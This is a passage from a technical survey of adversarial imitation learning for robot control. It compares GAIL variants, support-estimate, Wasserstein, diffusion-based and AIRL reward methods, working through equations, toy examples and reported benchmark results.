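A discriminator that outputs one half for every input has a loss of 0.69. The paper attributes the smaller gap to broader expert data, which give the discriminator less opportunity to overfit. A measure of each input's influence supports this explanation. Without noise, the discriminator relied heavily on a few features, but at a noise level of 0.05 it used features more evenly.

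Another possible explanation is that noise helps by making the tracker match the agent. In the calculation, the gap was smallest when the two had equal noise, and it grew again when the tracker had more. Without noise, the tracker's smoothness is a shortcut feature that could identify it however well the agent runs. Varying both policies' noise together would help separate the effects of matching and breadth. The gap should shrink as the shared noise grows if breadth matters most, but stay small throughout if matching does.

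The results also show that confusing the discriminator is not a sufficient goal. The agent tracked best at 0.03, although the loss was closest to 0.69 at 0.05. In another test, the tracker earned reward both for following the recording and for resembling the agent. When the researchers removed the reward for following the recording, both policies failed at the task, but the tracker's discriminator reward stayed at about 0.69, the value for a perfect match.

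### Results on a physical robot

Policies trained with PDM transferred to a 1.5-metre humanoid robot, which walked, crawled, jumped, climbed stairs and performed a forward flip. A policy trained from a recording of a climb onto a 0.40-metre box also climbed a 0.56-metre box without sensing its height. Another, trained to get up from the floor, responded to a mild push by stepping and to a hard push by falling and getting up again. With the same simple task rewards, AMP failed to learn the climb, the recovery or the flip in simulation.

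These results suggest that the discriminator's reward can guide an agent somewhat beyond the recorded motion. But the task reward also encouraged the robot to reach the box or stand upright, so the results are not due to the discriminator alone. Training took about 20 hours on one graphics card, and each round took 1.5 to 2 times as long as with a single policy. Agents could still reproduce only part of a recording.

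### Treating the agent's samples as unlabelled

PDM makes the expert's samples more like the agent's, but still labels all the agent's data as non-expert. Xu and Denil instead treat the agent's samples as unlabelled, because a partly trained agent sometimes behaves as well as the expert. Their discriminator distinguishes success from failure, using the demonstrations as known successes.

Suppose a share η of the agent's samples are successes with the same distribution as the expert's, and the rest are failures with distribution ρ_F:

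ρ_π = ηρ_E + (1 − η)ρ_F

If the failures had labels, the classification loss would be

L = η E_{ρ_E}[−log D] + (1 − η) E_{ρ_F}[−log(1 − D)]

The mixture formula replaces the unknown average over failures with two averages that we can estimate:

L = η E_{ρ_E}[−log D] + E_{ρ_π}[−log(1 − D)] − η E_{ρ_E}[−log(1 − D)]

The middle term penalises high scores for all of the agent's samples, as in GAIL. The last term removes the part of that penalty that applies to successes.

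Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, show that a flexible network can exploit this loss. Suppose D is 0.99 on every demonstration and 0.01 on every agent sample, with η = 0.5. The last two terms then add up to 0.01 − 2.30 = −2.29. They are supposed to estimate the loss on failures, which cannot be negative. Kiryo and colleagues therefore use

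L = η E_{ρ_E}[−log D] + max(0, E_{ρ_π}[−log(1 − D)] − η E_{ρ_E}[−log(1 − D)])

When the difference becomes negative, their algorithm reverses the gradient, which raises D on the agent's samples and lowers it on the demonstrations. In a test with 100 labelled handwritten digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones, the original loss overfitted and the corrected loss did not. (The GAIL version that Xu and Denil print swaps expert and agent inside the correction, but their general formula agrees with the one above.)

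### What the assumed proportion does

The corrected loss makes perfect separation undesirable. Suppose the discriminator gives each agent sample either the same score as the demonstrations or zero. To keep the difference from becoming negative, it must give the demonstrations' score to at least a share η of the agent's samples. Which samples get that score depends on how the network measures similarity to the demonstrations, not on the loss, so an irrelevant feature can still affect the scores more than relevant behaviour does.

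With unlimited data and a correct η, the loss is smallest at D = ηρ_E/ρ_π. This value increases with ρ_E/ρ_π, as the output of GAIL's ideal discriminator does, so the two discriminators rank state-action pairs in the same order. The main advantage of the new loss must therefore come from how it treats finite data.

Xu and Denil tested this on lifting a banana-shaped object, a task where GAIL's discriminator had rejected a growing share of held-out demonstrations. With η = 0.5, the new discriminator accepted all the training and held-out demonstrations and rejected nearly all the recorded failures. It also accepted more of the agent's data as the agent improved, and the agent came close to expert performance. On a harder block-stacking task, the agent did much better than GAIL but fell short of the expert. Both methods used image augmentation, so augmentation alone doesn't explain the gain.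 The new loss also did better when the irrelevant objects had a different shape in the demonstrations, which is a true shortcut feature.

The discriminator classified everything as failure when η was too low and everything as success when η was too high. Xu and Denil chose values from 0.25 for walking to 0.7 for stacking. They kept η fixed, although they note that it should rise as the agent improves. Kiryo and colleagues found that underestimating the proportion of positives was more harmful than overestimating it by up to 20%, but the true proportion in their data was constant. An imitation agent may start with almost no successes, so a fixed η of 0.5 can make the discriminator classify many failures as successes early in training.

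The large comparison by Orsini and colleagues gives this method more limited support, since it was the best regulariser only on the two tasks with human demonstrations. Like other discriminators without a regulariser inside the network, it needed a very low learning rate. A proportion of 0.7 worked well on most tasks. The lower bound on the loss, which prevented overfitting in Kiryo and colleagues' tests, improved results on the walking robots but made them much worse on the robotic-hand tasks.

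### Replaying what the expert is known to do

Even if the discriminator does not memorise individual samples, a small number of demonstrations can misrepresent how often the expert visits each state. Suppose an episode of 100 steps starts in state 1 with probability 0.8 and in state 2 with probability 0.2. The expert's first action leads to either state with equal probability, and the episode then stays there. State 1 gives a reward of 1 at each of the remaining 99 steps, and state 2 gives no reward.

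By chance, six of ten recordings end in state 2. The agent can match this 60% share by taking a wrong action in state 2 that always keeps it there, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. This mistake creates a mismatch at the first step but removes one at each of the other 99, so the agent matches the recordings better overall by making it. The mistake lowers the expected return from 49.5 to 39.6. Behavioural cloning would avoid it if at least one recording starts in state 2.

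In *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022) combine the strengths of both approaches. They train a cloned policy, run it many times in a simulator and add its rollouts to the expert data. In the example, repeating the expert's known action brings the estimated share of state 2 close to 50%.

The cloned policy is unreliable where it has little data, so each state receives a weight M(s) between 0 and 1 for how well the policy is likely to know the expert's action. Let P be the product of these weights from the start of an episode to the current step. The estimated average of any function f is then

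Ê(f) = E_replay[f · P] + E_recorded[f · (1 − P)]

Replayed data count as long as the policy has stayed in familiar states, and the original recordings supply the rest. The product matters because a single unreliable action can lead the policy to states the expert would not have visited.

### What replay estimation guarantees

For a deterministic expert, S states, H steps per episode and N demonstrations, the worst-case losses in return, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, are as follows.

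| Method | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | SH²/N |
| Matching the recorded frequencies | H√(S/N) |
| Replay estimation | the smaller of SH^(3/2)/N and H√(S/N) |

With two states, 1,000 steps and 200,000 demonstrations, these expressions equal 10, 3.2 and 0.3. Replay estimation has a better bound than matching only when N exceeds SH, which is 2,000 demonstrations in this example. The guarantee also assumes known environment dynamics and unlimited replays. Extending it to larger problems requires a learner that can recover the expert's underlying parameters, which is harder than predicting the expert's actions.

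Swamy and colleagues' experiments used at most 20 demonstrations of about 1,000 steps each, so this bound does not explain their results. They compared replay estimation with a strengthened version of GAIL that already included a gradient penalty. To set the weights, they trained five cloned policies and gave less weight to states where the policies disagreed. They then added 100 replayed episodes to the expert data.

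With twelve demonstrations on a simulated walking robot, replay estimation nearly matched the expert, while the strengthened GAIL made little progress. All four ways of setting the weights worked, including one that used the expert's true actions for comparison. The environment was almost deterministic, so Swamy and colleagues suggest that random starting positions provided enough variation for replay to help. Replay estimation also did better when they added noise to the environment. They later tuned the baseline and fixed errors in their code, which narrowed but did not remove this advantage.

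The replayed episodes also gave the discriminator far more expert samples, which may have reduced memorisation. Swamy and colleagues did not score held-out demonstrations, so we cannot separate this effect from that of more accurate visit frequencies.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PDM | A simulator and a recording that a policy can track | A poor tracker becomes the standard for the agent |
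| Positive-unlabelled learning | A good estimate of the agent's share of successes | The discriminator accepts failures or rejects successes |
| Replay estimation | A simulator, the expert's actions and a measure of the cloned policy's reliability | Cloning mistakes enter the expert data |

PDM suits robot movements for which people can record body positions but not motor commands. Replay estimation needs those commands because it uses cloning, which learns them directly. When an agent must learn on a physical robot, positive-unlabelled learning needs the least robot time of the three, since it requires no additional rollouts.

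They also differ in the expert data they can add for states far from the demonstrations. PDM can add new examples of recovery if its tracker returns to the recording. Replay estimation gives little weight to rollouts once they enter states where the cloned policies disagree, so it adds least where the expert's behaviour is most uncertain. Positive-unlabelled learning adds no expert data, but a good recovery by the agent can still score highly if the network detects its similarity to the demonstrations.

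## Replacing the classifier with support estimates, distances or diffusion models

The remedies described so far keep the classifier and either restrain its training or change its data. Other methods build the reward from a quantity that should change gradually with distance from the demonstrations, so that an agent slightly off the expert's path earns more for moving back towards it. Each of these methods must assume something about which unseen states resemble the expert's.

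### Random Expert Distillation

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, reward the agent for staying within their estimate of the expert's support. Their method, RED, starts with a neural network f whose random weights never change. A second network g learns to reproduce f's outputs on the demonstrations, and the reward is

r(s,a) = exp(−σ‖g(s,a) − f(s,a)‖²)

The two networks agree closely on pairs that resemble the demonstrations and usually disagree elsewhere, where g had no training data. RED sets the constant σ so that most demonstrated pairs receive a reward of nearly 1. It never uses the agent's data to train the reward, so it cannot penalise good behaviour just because the agent produced it.

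To see how this reward falls off, suppose both networks are linear and all the demonstrations lie on one line through the origin. Training makes g match f everywhere on that line but doesn't change how g varies at right angles to the line, so the average squared error grows with the square of the distance d from the line. If σ is set so that the exponent is −d², the reward is 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.02 at 2 and 0.0001 at 3. The reward declines smoothly near the line but is almost flat further out, like the GAIL reward at low logits. It also stays at 1 along the line, however far the agent goes past the last demonstration. Real networks are not linear, but they also extrapolate in ways that the demonstrations do not determine.

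The flat outer region may explain why, on two of five simulated robots (HalfCheetah and Ant), RED did well only when the agent started from a cloned policy. GAIL could start from a random one, and Wang and colleagues suspect that its changing reward encourages more exploration. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) also notes that RED can struggle when the initial policy is far from the expert. The paper's method estimates the agent's distribution as well as the expert's, which encourages exploration early in training.

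With four demonstrations per robot, RED matched or beat GAIL's average on Hopper, Reacher and Ant, and its scores varied much less between evaluation runs on all five robots. But the comparison probably favoured RED, which learned from complete trajectories. The GAIL scores for Hopper and HalfCheetah are the same as those in Ho and Ermon's paper, where GAIL learned from only every twentieth state-action pair.

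In a driving simulator with one human demonstration, cars trained with RED covered an average of 4,825 units of a 7,485-unit track, compared with 795 for GAIL and 1,033 for cloning. Wang and colleagues observed that the GAIL policy often lost the ability to avoid an obstacle after a discriminator update. But RED's reward also included a penalty for ending an episode in an unfamiliar state, and GAIL's apparently did not, so the fixed reward may not explain the whole difference.

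### Multiplying the two rewards

The same group later tested RED with sparser data and combined it with GAIL. In support-weighted adversarial imitation learning (SAIL), Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use the reward

r(s,a) = r_RED(s,a) · D(s,a)

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. Using the usual GAIL reward, −log(1 − D), as the second factor generally worked less well than using the bounded version.

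For the test, they kept every twentieth pair of each demonstration, which left 200 pairs for each robot except the humanoid, which had 4,000. The table shows the best of five training runs for each method.

| Robot | RED | GAIL | GAIL with D as reward | SAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,057 | 3,827 | 3,811 | 3,812 | 3,778 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 4,605 | 4,510 | 4,632 | 4,160 |
| Walker2d | 2,373 | 5,295 | 5,388 | 5,439 | 5,506 |
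| Ant | 1,006 | 1,013 | 3,413 | 4,176 | 4,821 |
| Humanoid | 6,012 | 8,781 | 10,133 | 10,590 | 10,413 |

RED did badly with sparse demonstrations. The clearest case is Hopper, where RED had scored 3,626 with complete trajectories and no cloned starting policy. On HalfCheetah, a score of zero means the robot hardly moved. This can happen because RED does not lower the reward for a familiar state that the agent visits too often. SAIL's discriminator does lower it, which may be why the product of the two rewards worked on HalfCheetah even though RED alone failed.

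Much of SAIL's advantage over ordinary GAIL comes from bounding the reward. On Ant, replacing −log(1 − D) with D raised GAIL's score by 2,400, and the support estimate added about another 760. On the humanoid, the support estimate mainly removed occasional falls, so the standard deviation over 50 evaluation runs dropped from 1,859 to 52.

Wang and colleagues prove that the product identifies pairs outside the expert's support at least as fast as the better of its two factors. This is because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than either number. For the same reason, multiplying the factors cannot raise a reward that is too low. If the demonstrations lack a sensible recovery that has D = 0.3 and a RED score of 0.2, SAIL's reward for it is only 0.06.

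SAIL also reduced the incentive to prolong an episode. In Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags, the agents learned from ten human demonstrations. When episodes no longer ended early, GAIL sometimes hovered over the landing site to collect more reward and scored 170, compared with 257 for SAIL and 254 for the human. SAIL still alternated between hovering and landing during training, so some of the incentive remained.

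### Wasserstein distances

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another, using the cheapest possible plan. If c(x,y) is the cost of moving from pair x to pair y, then

W(ρ_E, ρ_π) = min over transport plans:  E[c(x,y)]

When c is a proper distance, this equals

max over f:  E_{ρ_E}[f] − E_{ρ_π}[f],  with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c(x,y) for all x and y

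*Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xiao et al., 2019) uses the maximising f as the agent's reward. Suppose the expert always visits the point 0 and the agent always visits the point d. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum for any d other than zero, so it does not fall as the agent gets closer to the expert. The Wasserstein distance is d, and the maximising f falls by one unit for each unit of distance from 0 to d. The reward therefore has a useful slope even though the two distributions do not overlap. Outside the interval between 0 and d, f can take any values that respect the limit, so the reward there is again an extrapolation.

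To enforce the limit, Xiao and colleagues compare expert pairs y with agent pairs x and subtract a penalty from the objective:

ε · exp([r(y) − r(x) − c(x,y)]/ε)

With ε = 0.01, the penalty is 220 if the difference in reward exceeds the distance by 0.1, and almost zero if it falls short by 0.1. The gradient penalty instead limits the slope at points between the two data sets.

Xiao and colleagues also interpret GAIL as optimal transport with a constant cost. But the constraint in their derivation, log(1 − D(y)) + log D(x) ≤ c(x,y), holds for every non-negative cost because both logarithms are negative. The cost therefore has no effect on GAIL's objective, which contains no information about distance.

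They report that their method outperformed earlier ones with a single demonstration, but later comparisons were less favourable. In experiments by Lai and colleagues, the method never succeeded at FetchPick, a block-lifting task, at any of five difficulty levels. However, Lai and colleagues list its regularisation value for this task as zero, so the runs may not have enforced the limit on the reward's slope. Their results are therefore weak evidence against the Wasserstein distance itself.

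### How a diffusion model becomes a discriminator

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. Training mixes each data point x with Gaussian noise ε and asks the network to predict that noise from the result:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

L = ‖ε − ε_φ(x_t, t)‖²

Here ε_φ is the network's prediction, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases, so later steps contain more noise. A model trained only to minimise L on expert data should predict the noise better for expert-like pairs than for others.

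DiffAIL (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) turns this error, L, into a discriminator by averaging exp(−L) over the diffusion steps. SD2AIL (2025) keeps this discriminator and adds synthetic demonstrations from a diffusion model.

DiffAIL classifies a pair as expert whenever L is below log 2, about 0.69. Lai and colleagues object that this fixed boundary may not match the real one between expert and agent, but an ordinary classifier also has a fixed boundary, at a logit of zero, and learns to place the data on the correct side. A better reason for concern is that some of the noise is unpredictable, which keeps L above zero even for expert pairs. If L cannot fall below 0.3, for example, D cannot rise above 0.74.

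Their own method, DRAIL, gives the network a label c as an additional input, 1 for expert and 0 for agent. To score a pair, it draws one random step out of 1,000 and one random noise sample, corrupts the pair, and predicts the noise once under each label. This produces two errors, L₊ for the expert label and L₋ for the agent label, and the discriminator is

D = e^(−L₊) / (e^(−L₊) + e^(−L₋)) = sigmoid(L₋ − L₊)

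If L₊ is 0.2 and L₋ is 1.2, then D is 0.73. Error that is the same under both labels cancels, which removes DiffAIL's difficulty with unpredictable noise. DRAIL then updates the network with GAIL's cross-entropy loss, and PPO trains the policy. In most tasks, the reward is the logit, which is simply

r(s,a) = L₋ − L₊

Lai and colleagues justify DRAIL's reward on the grounds that a diffusion model's error bounds how unlikely a data point is. That holds for a network trained to minimise the error, but DRAIL trains its network only to classify, using a cross-entropy loss that even encourages large errors under the wrong label. With unlimited data and capacity, its logit would be log(ρ_E/ρ_π), the same as GAIL's. Any advantage over GAIL must therefore come from how the network generalises from limited data.

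The random noise could be an important part of that advantage. DRAIL's network never receives a clean pair, so it cannot easily recognise a demonstration by its exact values. Training an ordinary discriminator with the same noise on its inputs would test whether the diffusion architecture adds anything, but Lai and colleagues do not report this experiment.

### Doubling the noise in FetchPush

In FetchPush, a simulated robot arm pushes a block to a target. Lai and colleagues used 664 demonstrations and trained agents with starting positions and targets that varied more than those in the demonstrations. The adversarial methods could practise in the unfamiliar situations, but their rewards came from demonstrations that did not cover those situations. Behavioural cloning and Diffusion Policy, which uses a diffusion model to choose actions, learned from the demonstrations alone. The table gives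 average success rates in percent.

| Noise relative to demonstrations | Cloning | Diffusion Policy | GAIL | Wasserstein | DiffAIL | DRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 99 | 94 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| 1.25 | 89 | 97 | 94 | 79 | 76 | 96 |
| 1.5 | 82 | 89 | 34 | 92 | 94 | 96 |
| 1.75 | 71 | 85 | 44 | 0 | 56 | 96 |
| 2 | 64 | 79 | 17 | 0 | 41 | 99 |

All the methods worked when the noise matched the demonstrations. With twice as much noise, DRAIL succeeded over 95% of the time, compared with 79% for Diffusion Policy and 41% for DiffAIL. DiffAIL's standard deviation was 48 percentage points, because some runs failed completely while others did well.

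These results support DRAIL as a complete system, but they don't isolate the effect of a smoother reward. On this task, DRAIL's network had 1,024 units per layer, compared with 64 for GAIL, and its discriminator learning rate was 125 times higher. Lai and colleagues also adjusted the learning rates at different noise levels. Their table of final scores omits GAIL with a gradient penalty, the most obvious alternative way to smooth the reward.

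### Fewer demonstrations

They then reduced the number of expert pairs in FetchPush, with the noise at 1.5 times the demonstrations' level.

| Expert pairs | Diffusion Policy | GAIL | DiffAIL | DRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,311 | 89% | 34% | 94% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 24% | 56% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 87% | 44% | 38% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 84% | 33% | 47% | 86% |

DRAIL needed the least data to do well, although at 2,000 pairs its lead over Diffusion Policy was much smaller than the variation between its own runs. GAIL did about as badly with 20,311 pairs as with 2,000. Its poor results are more likely to be due mainly to unstable training or the difference in starting positions than to memorisation of a small sample, because ten times as much data should have reduced memorisation.

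Results on a two-legged walking robot are more consistent with memorisation. When the demonstrations were reduced from five trajectories to one, GAIL's score dropped from 3,581 to 961, while DRAIL's dropped only from 5,381 to 4,960. None of these experiments scored held-out demonstrations, so we cannot tell how much DRAIL reduced the held-out gap.

Other methods beat DRAIL on some tasks. DiffAIL did slightly better at all five noise levels when a robotic hand had to rotate a block. Cloning was marginally ahead on the walking robot with all five trajectories. It also beat DRAIL by 96% to 83% when a four-legged robot had to reach a goal from its usual starting pose, and by 65% to 40% with a little noise in that pose. In FetchPick, DRAIL succeeded 50% of the time at 1.75 times the usual noise but 87% of the time at twice the usual noise. More noise should make the task harder, so differences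 of this size may reflect tuning or chance.

### Later tests and a teacher that also suggests actions

Other groups have since adopted or retested DRAIL. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) adapts it to score transitions between states, so demonstrations don't need recorded actions. The paper cites the original work for the claim that DRAIL overfits less than an ordinary discriminator.

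Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative test in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, where they reran DRAIL and several older methods with four random seeds. The comparison is not fully independent, because they were testing their own method, FA-OPD, and adapted some of DRAIL's code. The first four rows show success rates and the last two show returns.

| Task | GAIL | GAIL with variational bottleneck | DRAIL | FA-OPD |
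|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, goal | 65% | 77% | 71% | 82% |
| Maze | 69% | 64% | 78% | 87% |
| Hand rotation | 93% | 57% | 78% | 98% |
| FetchPick | 28% | 85% | 71% | 100% |
| Hopper | 2,922 | 2,878 | 3,183 | 3,359 |
| Walker2d | 1,698 | 1,157 | 3,123 | 4,164 |

DRAIL beat GAIL on five of the six tasks, which supports the direction of the original result. GAIL did better on hand rotation, where Lai and colleagues had reported 94% for DRAIL and 44% for GAIL in their main experiment. DRAIL also lost to the variational bottleneck on two tasks. With 1,000 expert pairs on Walker2d, it scored 1,459, far below the 4,960 in the original test on what appears to be the same robot. The demonstrations, tuning or length of training may explain the gap, but DRAIL's efficiency with small data sets is less certain than the first results suggested.

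FA-OPD replaces diffusion with flow matching, which moves random noise towards a data point along a straight line. A network learns to predict the direction of movement, and its squared error under each label plays the same role as in DRAIL:

r(s,a) = (Error under agent label − Error under expert label)/τ,  with τ = 0.1

The network also generates an expert-like action a_G in each state the agent visits, and the agent's objective includes the penalty β‖a − a_G‖². This resembles DAgger, except that the actions come from a network trained on the demonstrations, and no human or other expert checks them.

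Wan and colleagues added this second signal partly because the learned reward may extrapolate poorly when the agent drifts far from the demonstrations. In FetchPick, agents with β = 0.5, 1 or 2 learned faster and performed better than agents trained on the reward alone, while β = 10 slowed learning. FA-OPD's lead therefore cannot be attributed to its reward alone. The suggested actions may also be wrong in unfamiliar states, because they come from the same network and demonstrations as the reward.

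### The wall problem

A gradual reward helps only if the states that the method treats as close to the expert's are in fact good. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent cannot reach the expert's state from a state that is close to it in a straight line, but can reach it from one farther away.

Suppose the expert stands at a goal beside a thin wall. The agent starts 0.2 m away on the other side and must walk 5 m along the wall and 5 m back to reach the goal. It covers 0.5 m per step, so the trip takes 20 steps. The table compares a smooth reward equal to the negative straight-line distance to the goal with a narrow reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor is 0.99.

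| Behaviour | Return with smooth reward | Return with narrow reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the wall | −20 | 0 |
| Walk around it | −45 | 82 |

The smooth reward makes staying behind the wall the better choice, even for an agent that plans perfectly. The narrow reward makes the trip worthwhile but doesn't guide the agent around the wall. Better exploration might help the agent find the way, but it cannot fix the smooth reward, under which the trip isn't worth making. With a discount factor of 0.999, walking around the wall is better under both rewards, because the agent gives more weight to the time it will spend at the goal.

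The Wasserstein objective also has this flaw when c is straight-line distance. The agent's occupancy measure is 0.2 from the expert's if the agent stays put and about 0.45 if it walks around the wall, so staying put counts as the closer imitation even though it is the worse policy.

Units and scaling also affect what counts as close. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (2020) divides each input by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. If the expert's speed varies by 0.1 m/s and its hand height by 0.01 m, errors of those sizes count equally. This is a reasonable way to combine different units, but if a joint happens to stay almost still in a small sample, even a harmless movement of that joint counts as a large departure from the expert.

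Diffusion methods make a similar assumption by adding noise. If two positions are 0.2 m apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, even an ideal classifier can correctly identify the original position only 58% of the time. A network that receives the noisy position must therefore give similar scores to both sides of a thin wall. At steps with less noise, it can still learn to score the two sides differently if the training data show a difference.

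Yang and colleagues try to learn a better distance. Before imitation begins, they collect a small set of random movements, about 1% as much data as the later training uses. From these they train a value function that estimates how often an agent heading for one state will pass through another:

V(s, s₊, z) = φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊)

Here s is the starting state, s₊ is a state the agent may pass through, and z is its destination. The network φ converts each state into a list of numbers, and the method measures the distance between two states as ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖. By this measure, states on opposite sides of a wall can be far apart because the random data contain no direct route between them. The method reportedly reaches expert-level performance on several simulated robots from a single demonstration that does not include actions.

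The learned distance depends on what the random movements cover. A walking robot that moves at random soon falls, so its data contain few examples of regaining balance mid-stride. The distance is also the same in both directions, although many changes are easier in one direction. A robot can stumble and fall in a second, but getting up may take a long sequence of movements that neither the random data nor the demonstrations contain.

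## Reusing a trained discriminator as a fixed reward

Researchers usually train a new discriminator for each new agent, such as a robot with different legs, instead of reusing the one from a successful GAIL run as a fixed reward. *SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that discriminators for natural movement need retraining for nearly every new controller, so engineers have to keep the original motion data. *FMP* (November 2026), a paper on humanoid robots, describes the same limitation.

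### What a discriminator knows when training ends

If imitation succeeds completely, the ideal D is one half on every pair the expert visits. Fu and colleagues give this as the reason GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. The GAIL reward is then 0.69 for every such pair, so a new agent gains as much by repeating an easy part of the task as by finishing it. If the expert pauses before lifting a block, an agent that pauses forever earns as much reward as one that lifts the block.

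Training usually stops before that point, while the discriminator can still tell the expert from the latest agent, so what it has learned depends on that agent. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) study a student language model that imitates a teacher's answers. They prove that the ideal score for an answer is the log of a ratio, the teacher's probability of the answer divided by its probability among the negative examples, plus a constant for each prompt. Apart from that constant, this is GAIL's ideal logit.

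In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%. The first row below is theirs, and the other two follow from the same formula.

| Student's share of answer A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.77 |
| 80% | 0 |
| 95% | −1.56 |

The discriminator's score corrects the behavior of one particular student. If we freeze the discriminator when that student gives A too often, a new student trained on it will learn to give B every time. Even with the discriminator in the first row, a new student would learn to always give A, unless an entropy bonus or similar term preserved some variety.

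### A wrongly high reward that nothing corrects

Errors in unvisited states cause a further problem. Suppose there are two states, and at each step the agent can stay or switch. The true reward per step is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and the expert always stays in state 1. The first agent soon learned to do the same, so recent batches contain no data from state 2. D has drifted up to 0.8 in state 2 and is 0.5 in state 1. The table gives returns from state 1 with a discount factor of 0.95.

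| Behaviour | Return under the frozen GAIL reward | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | 13.9 | 20 |
| Move to state 2 and stay there | 31.3 | 1 |

The first agent never encounters the error because it no longer leaves state 1. A new agent that starts by moving at random spends half its time in state 2 and finds the higher reward almost immediately. In ordinary GAIL, its visits would become negative examples and lower D there. If each update lowered the logit by 0.1 × D, about 20 updates would reduce D to one half. With a frozen discriminator, the agent learns to stay in state 2.

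McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, observed this failure in a small simulated world where the agent was supposed to stay in the inner of two rooms. The reward was learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectory segments, not from demonstrations. The first agents mostly stayed inside, so the data barely covered the outer room, and the reward network sometimes gave states there a very high reward. Some new agents trained on the frozen reward did better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original.

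They also trained agents on HalfCheetah, the planar running robot, with ten reward-learning runs per setting and five new agents per run. Giving the first agent more practice, up to eight million steps, improved its performance but made the new agents worse. The number of comparisons stayed the same, but more of them involved good behaviour, so the reward network probably learned less about the clumsy movements a new agent starts with. GAIL's recent negative examples likewise become less varied as its agent improves.

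### How AIRL separates the reward from the policy

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Fu and colleagues, builds the discriminator so that part of it remains useful after training. It uses the policy's own action probability, which the algorithm already knows:

D = eᶠ / (eᶠ + π(a|s)),  with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and g and h are neural networks. The logit is therefore

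z = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) − log π(a|s)

When the agent matches the expert, z is 0 and the discriminator's output D is one half, as in GAIL, so D is no longer informative. But f, the network inside the discriminator, then equals log π_E(a|s), the log of the expert's action probability, and remains informative because it still differs between actions.

The terms with h are a shaping term. Over an endless episode their discounted sum is −h(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so they can't change which policy is best. For the same reason, demonstrations can't reveal how much shaping a reward contains. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that even complete knowledge of the expert's policy and the environment does not determine the true reward. It proves that a shaped reward is enough to compare policies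 in the same environment, and that log π_E is a shaped reward if the expert is optimal for a reward with an entropy bonus. The paper's method therefore initialises the reward from a cloned policy, but keeps training it instead of freezing it.

A shaped reward can fail when the environment changes. Suppose a goal lies one step to the agent's left, the agent earns 1 for each step it spends there, and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying at the goal is worth 10, and starting next to it is worth 9. A shaped reward that measures how much worse each action is than the best one gives 0 for moving left and −1.71 for moving right. If a wall then blocks the left side, the agent can only reach the goal by a detour to the right. Under the old shaped reward, pushing against the wall forever earns 0, while the detour earns a negative total. A reward that depends only on being at the goal still makes the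 detour worthwhile.

AIRL therefore keeps only g(s) for reuse. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic and all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. A chessboard on which a piece must move to an adjacent square each turn fails the last condition, because black squares link only to black ones. The reward could then include a hidden bonus for one colour and a matching penalty for the other. Letting the piece stay put would link all the squares. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how the environment and the policy-training algorithm affect reward recovery.

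The proof also assumes an ideal discriminator, so it doesn't rule out memorisation or errors in states that neither the expert nor the agent visited.

### AIRL's transfer experiments

In a random environment with 16 states, AIRL's state-only reward matched the true reward. It still produced the best policy after Fu and colleagues replaced all the transition probabilities, while a version whose reward also depended on the action did only slightly better than random behaviour. In a maze with a moved wall, only the state-only version reached the goal consistently.

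The hardest test used a four-legged robot. AIRL learned a reward from an intact robot running forwards, and a new policy then trained on that reward in a robot whose two front legs were shrunk and disabled. The new policy learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, and scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. GAIL's policy, which Fu and colleagues transferred without retraining, scored −59. This shows that GAIL's policy did not transfer, but the experiment did not test a new policy trained on GAIL's frozen discriminator.

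Restricting the reward to states lowers performance when the environment stays the same. In ordinary imitation on HalfCheetah, the state-only version scored 892, while the version that could use actions scored 1,840.

### Retraining new agents from scratch

*f-IRL* keeps the reward and the discriminator in separate networks. The discriminator estimates how much more often the expert visits each state than the agent does, and *f-IRL* uses this ratio to update the reward network. With one expert trajectory per robot, new agents trained on the final reward reached 93% of the expert's return on Hopper, 88% on Walker2d, 102% on HalfCheetah and 82% on Ant. A new agent trained on AIRL's reward reached −3% on HalfCheetah, but AIRL's original agent had reached only 19%, so freezing the reward was not the main problem.

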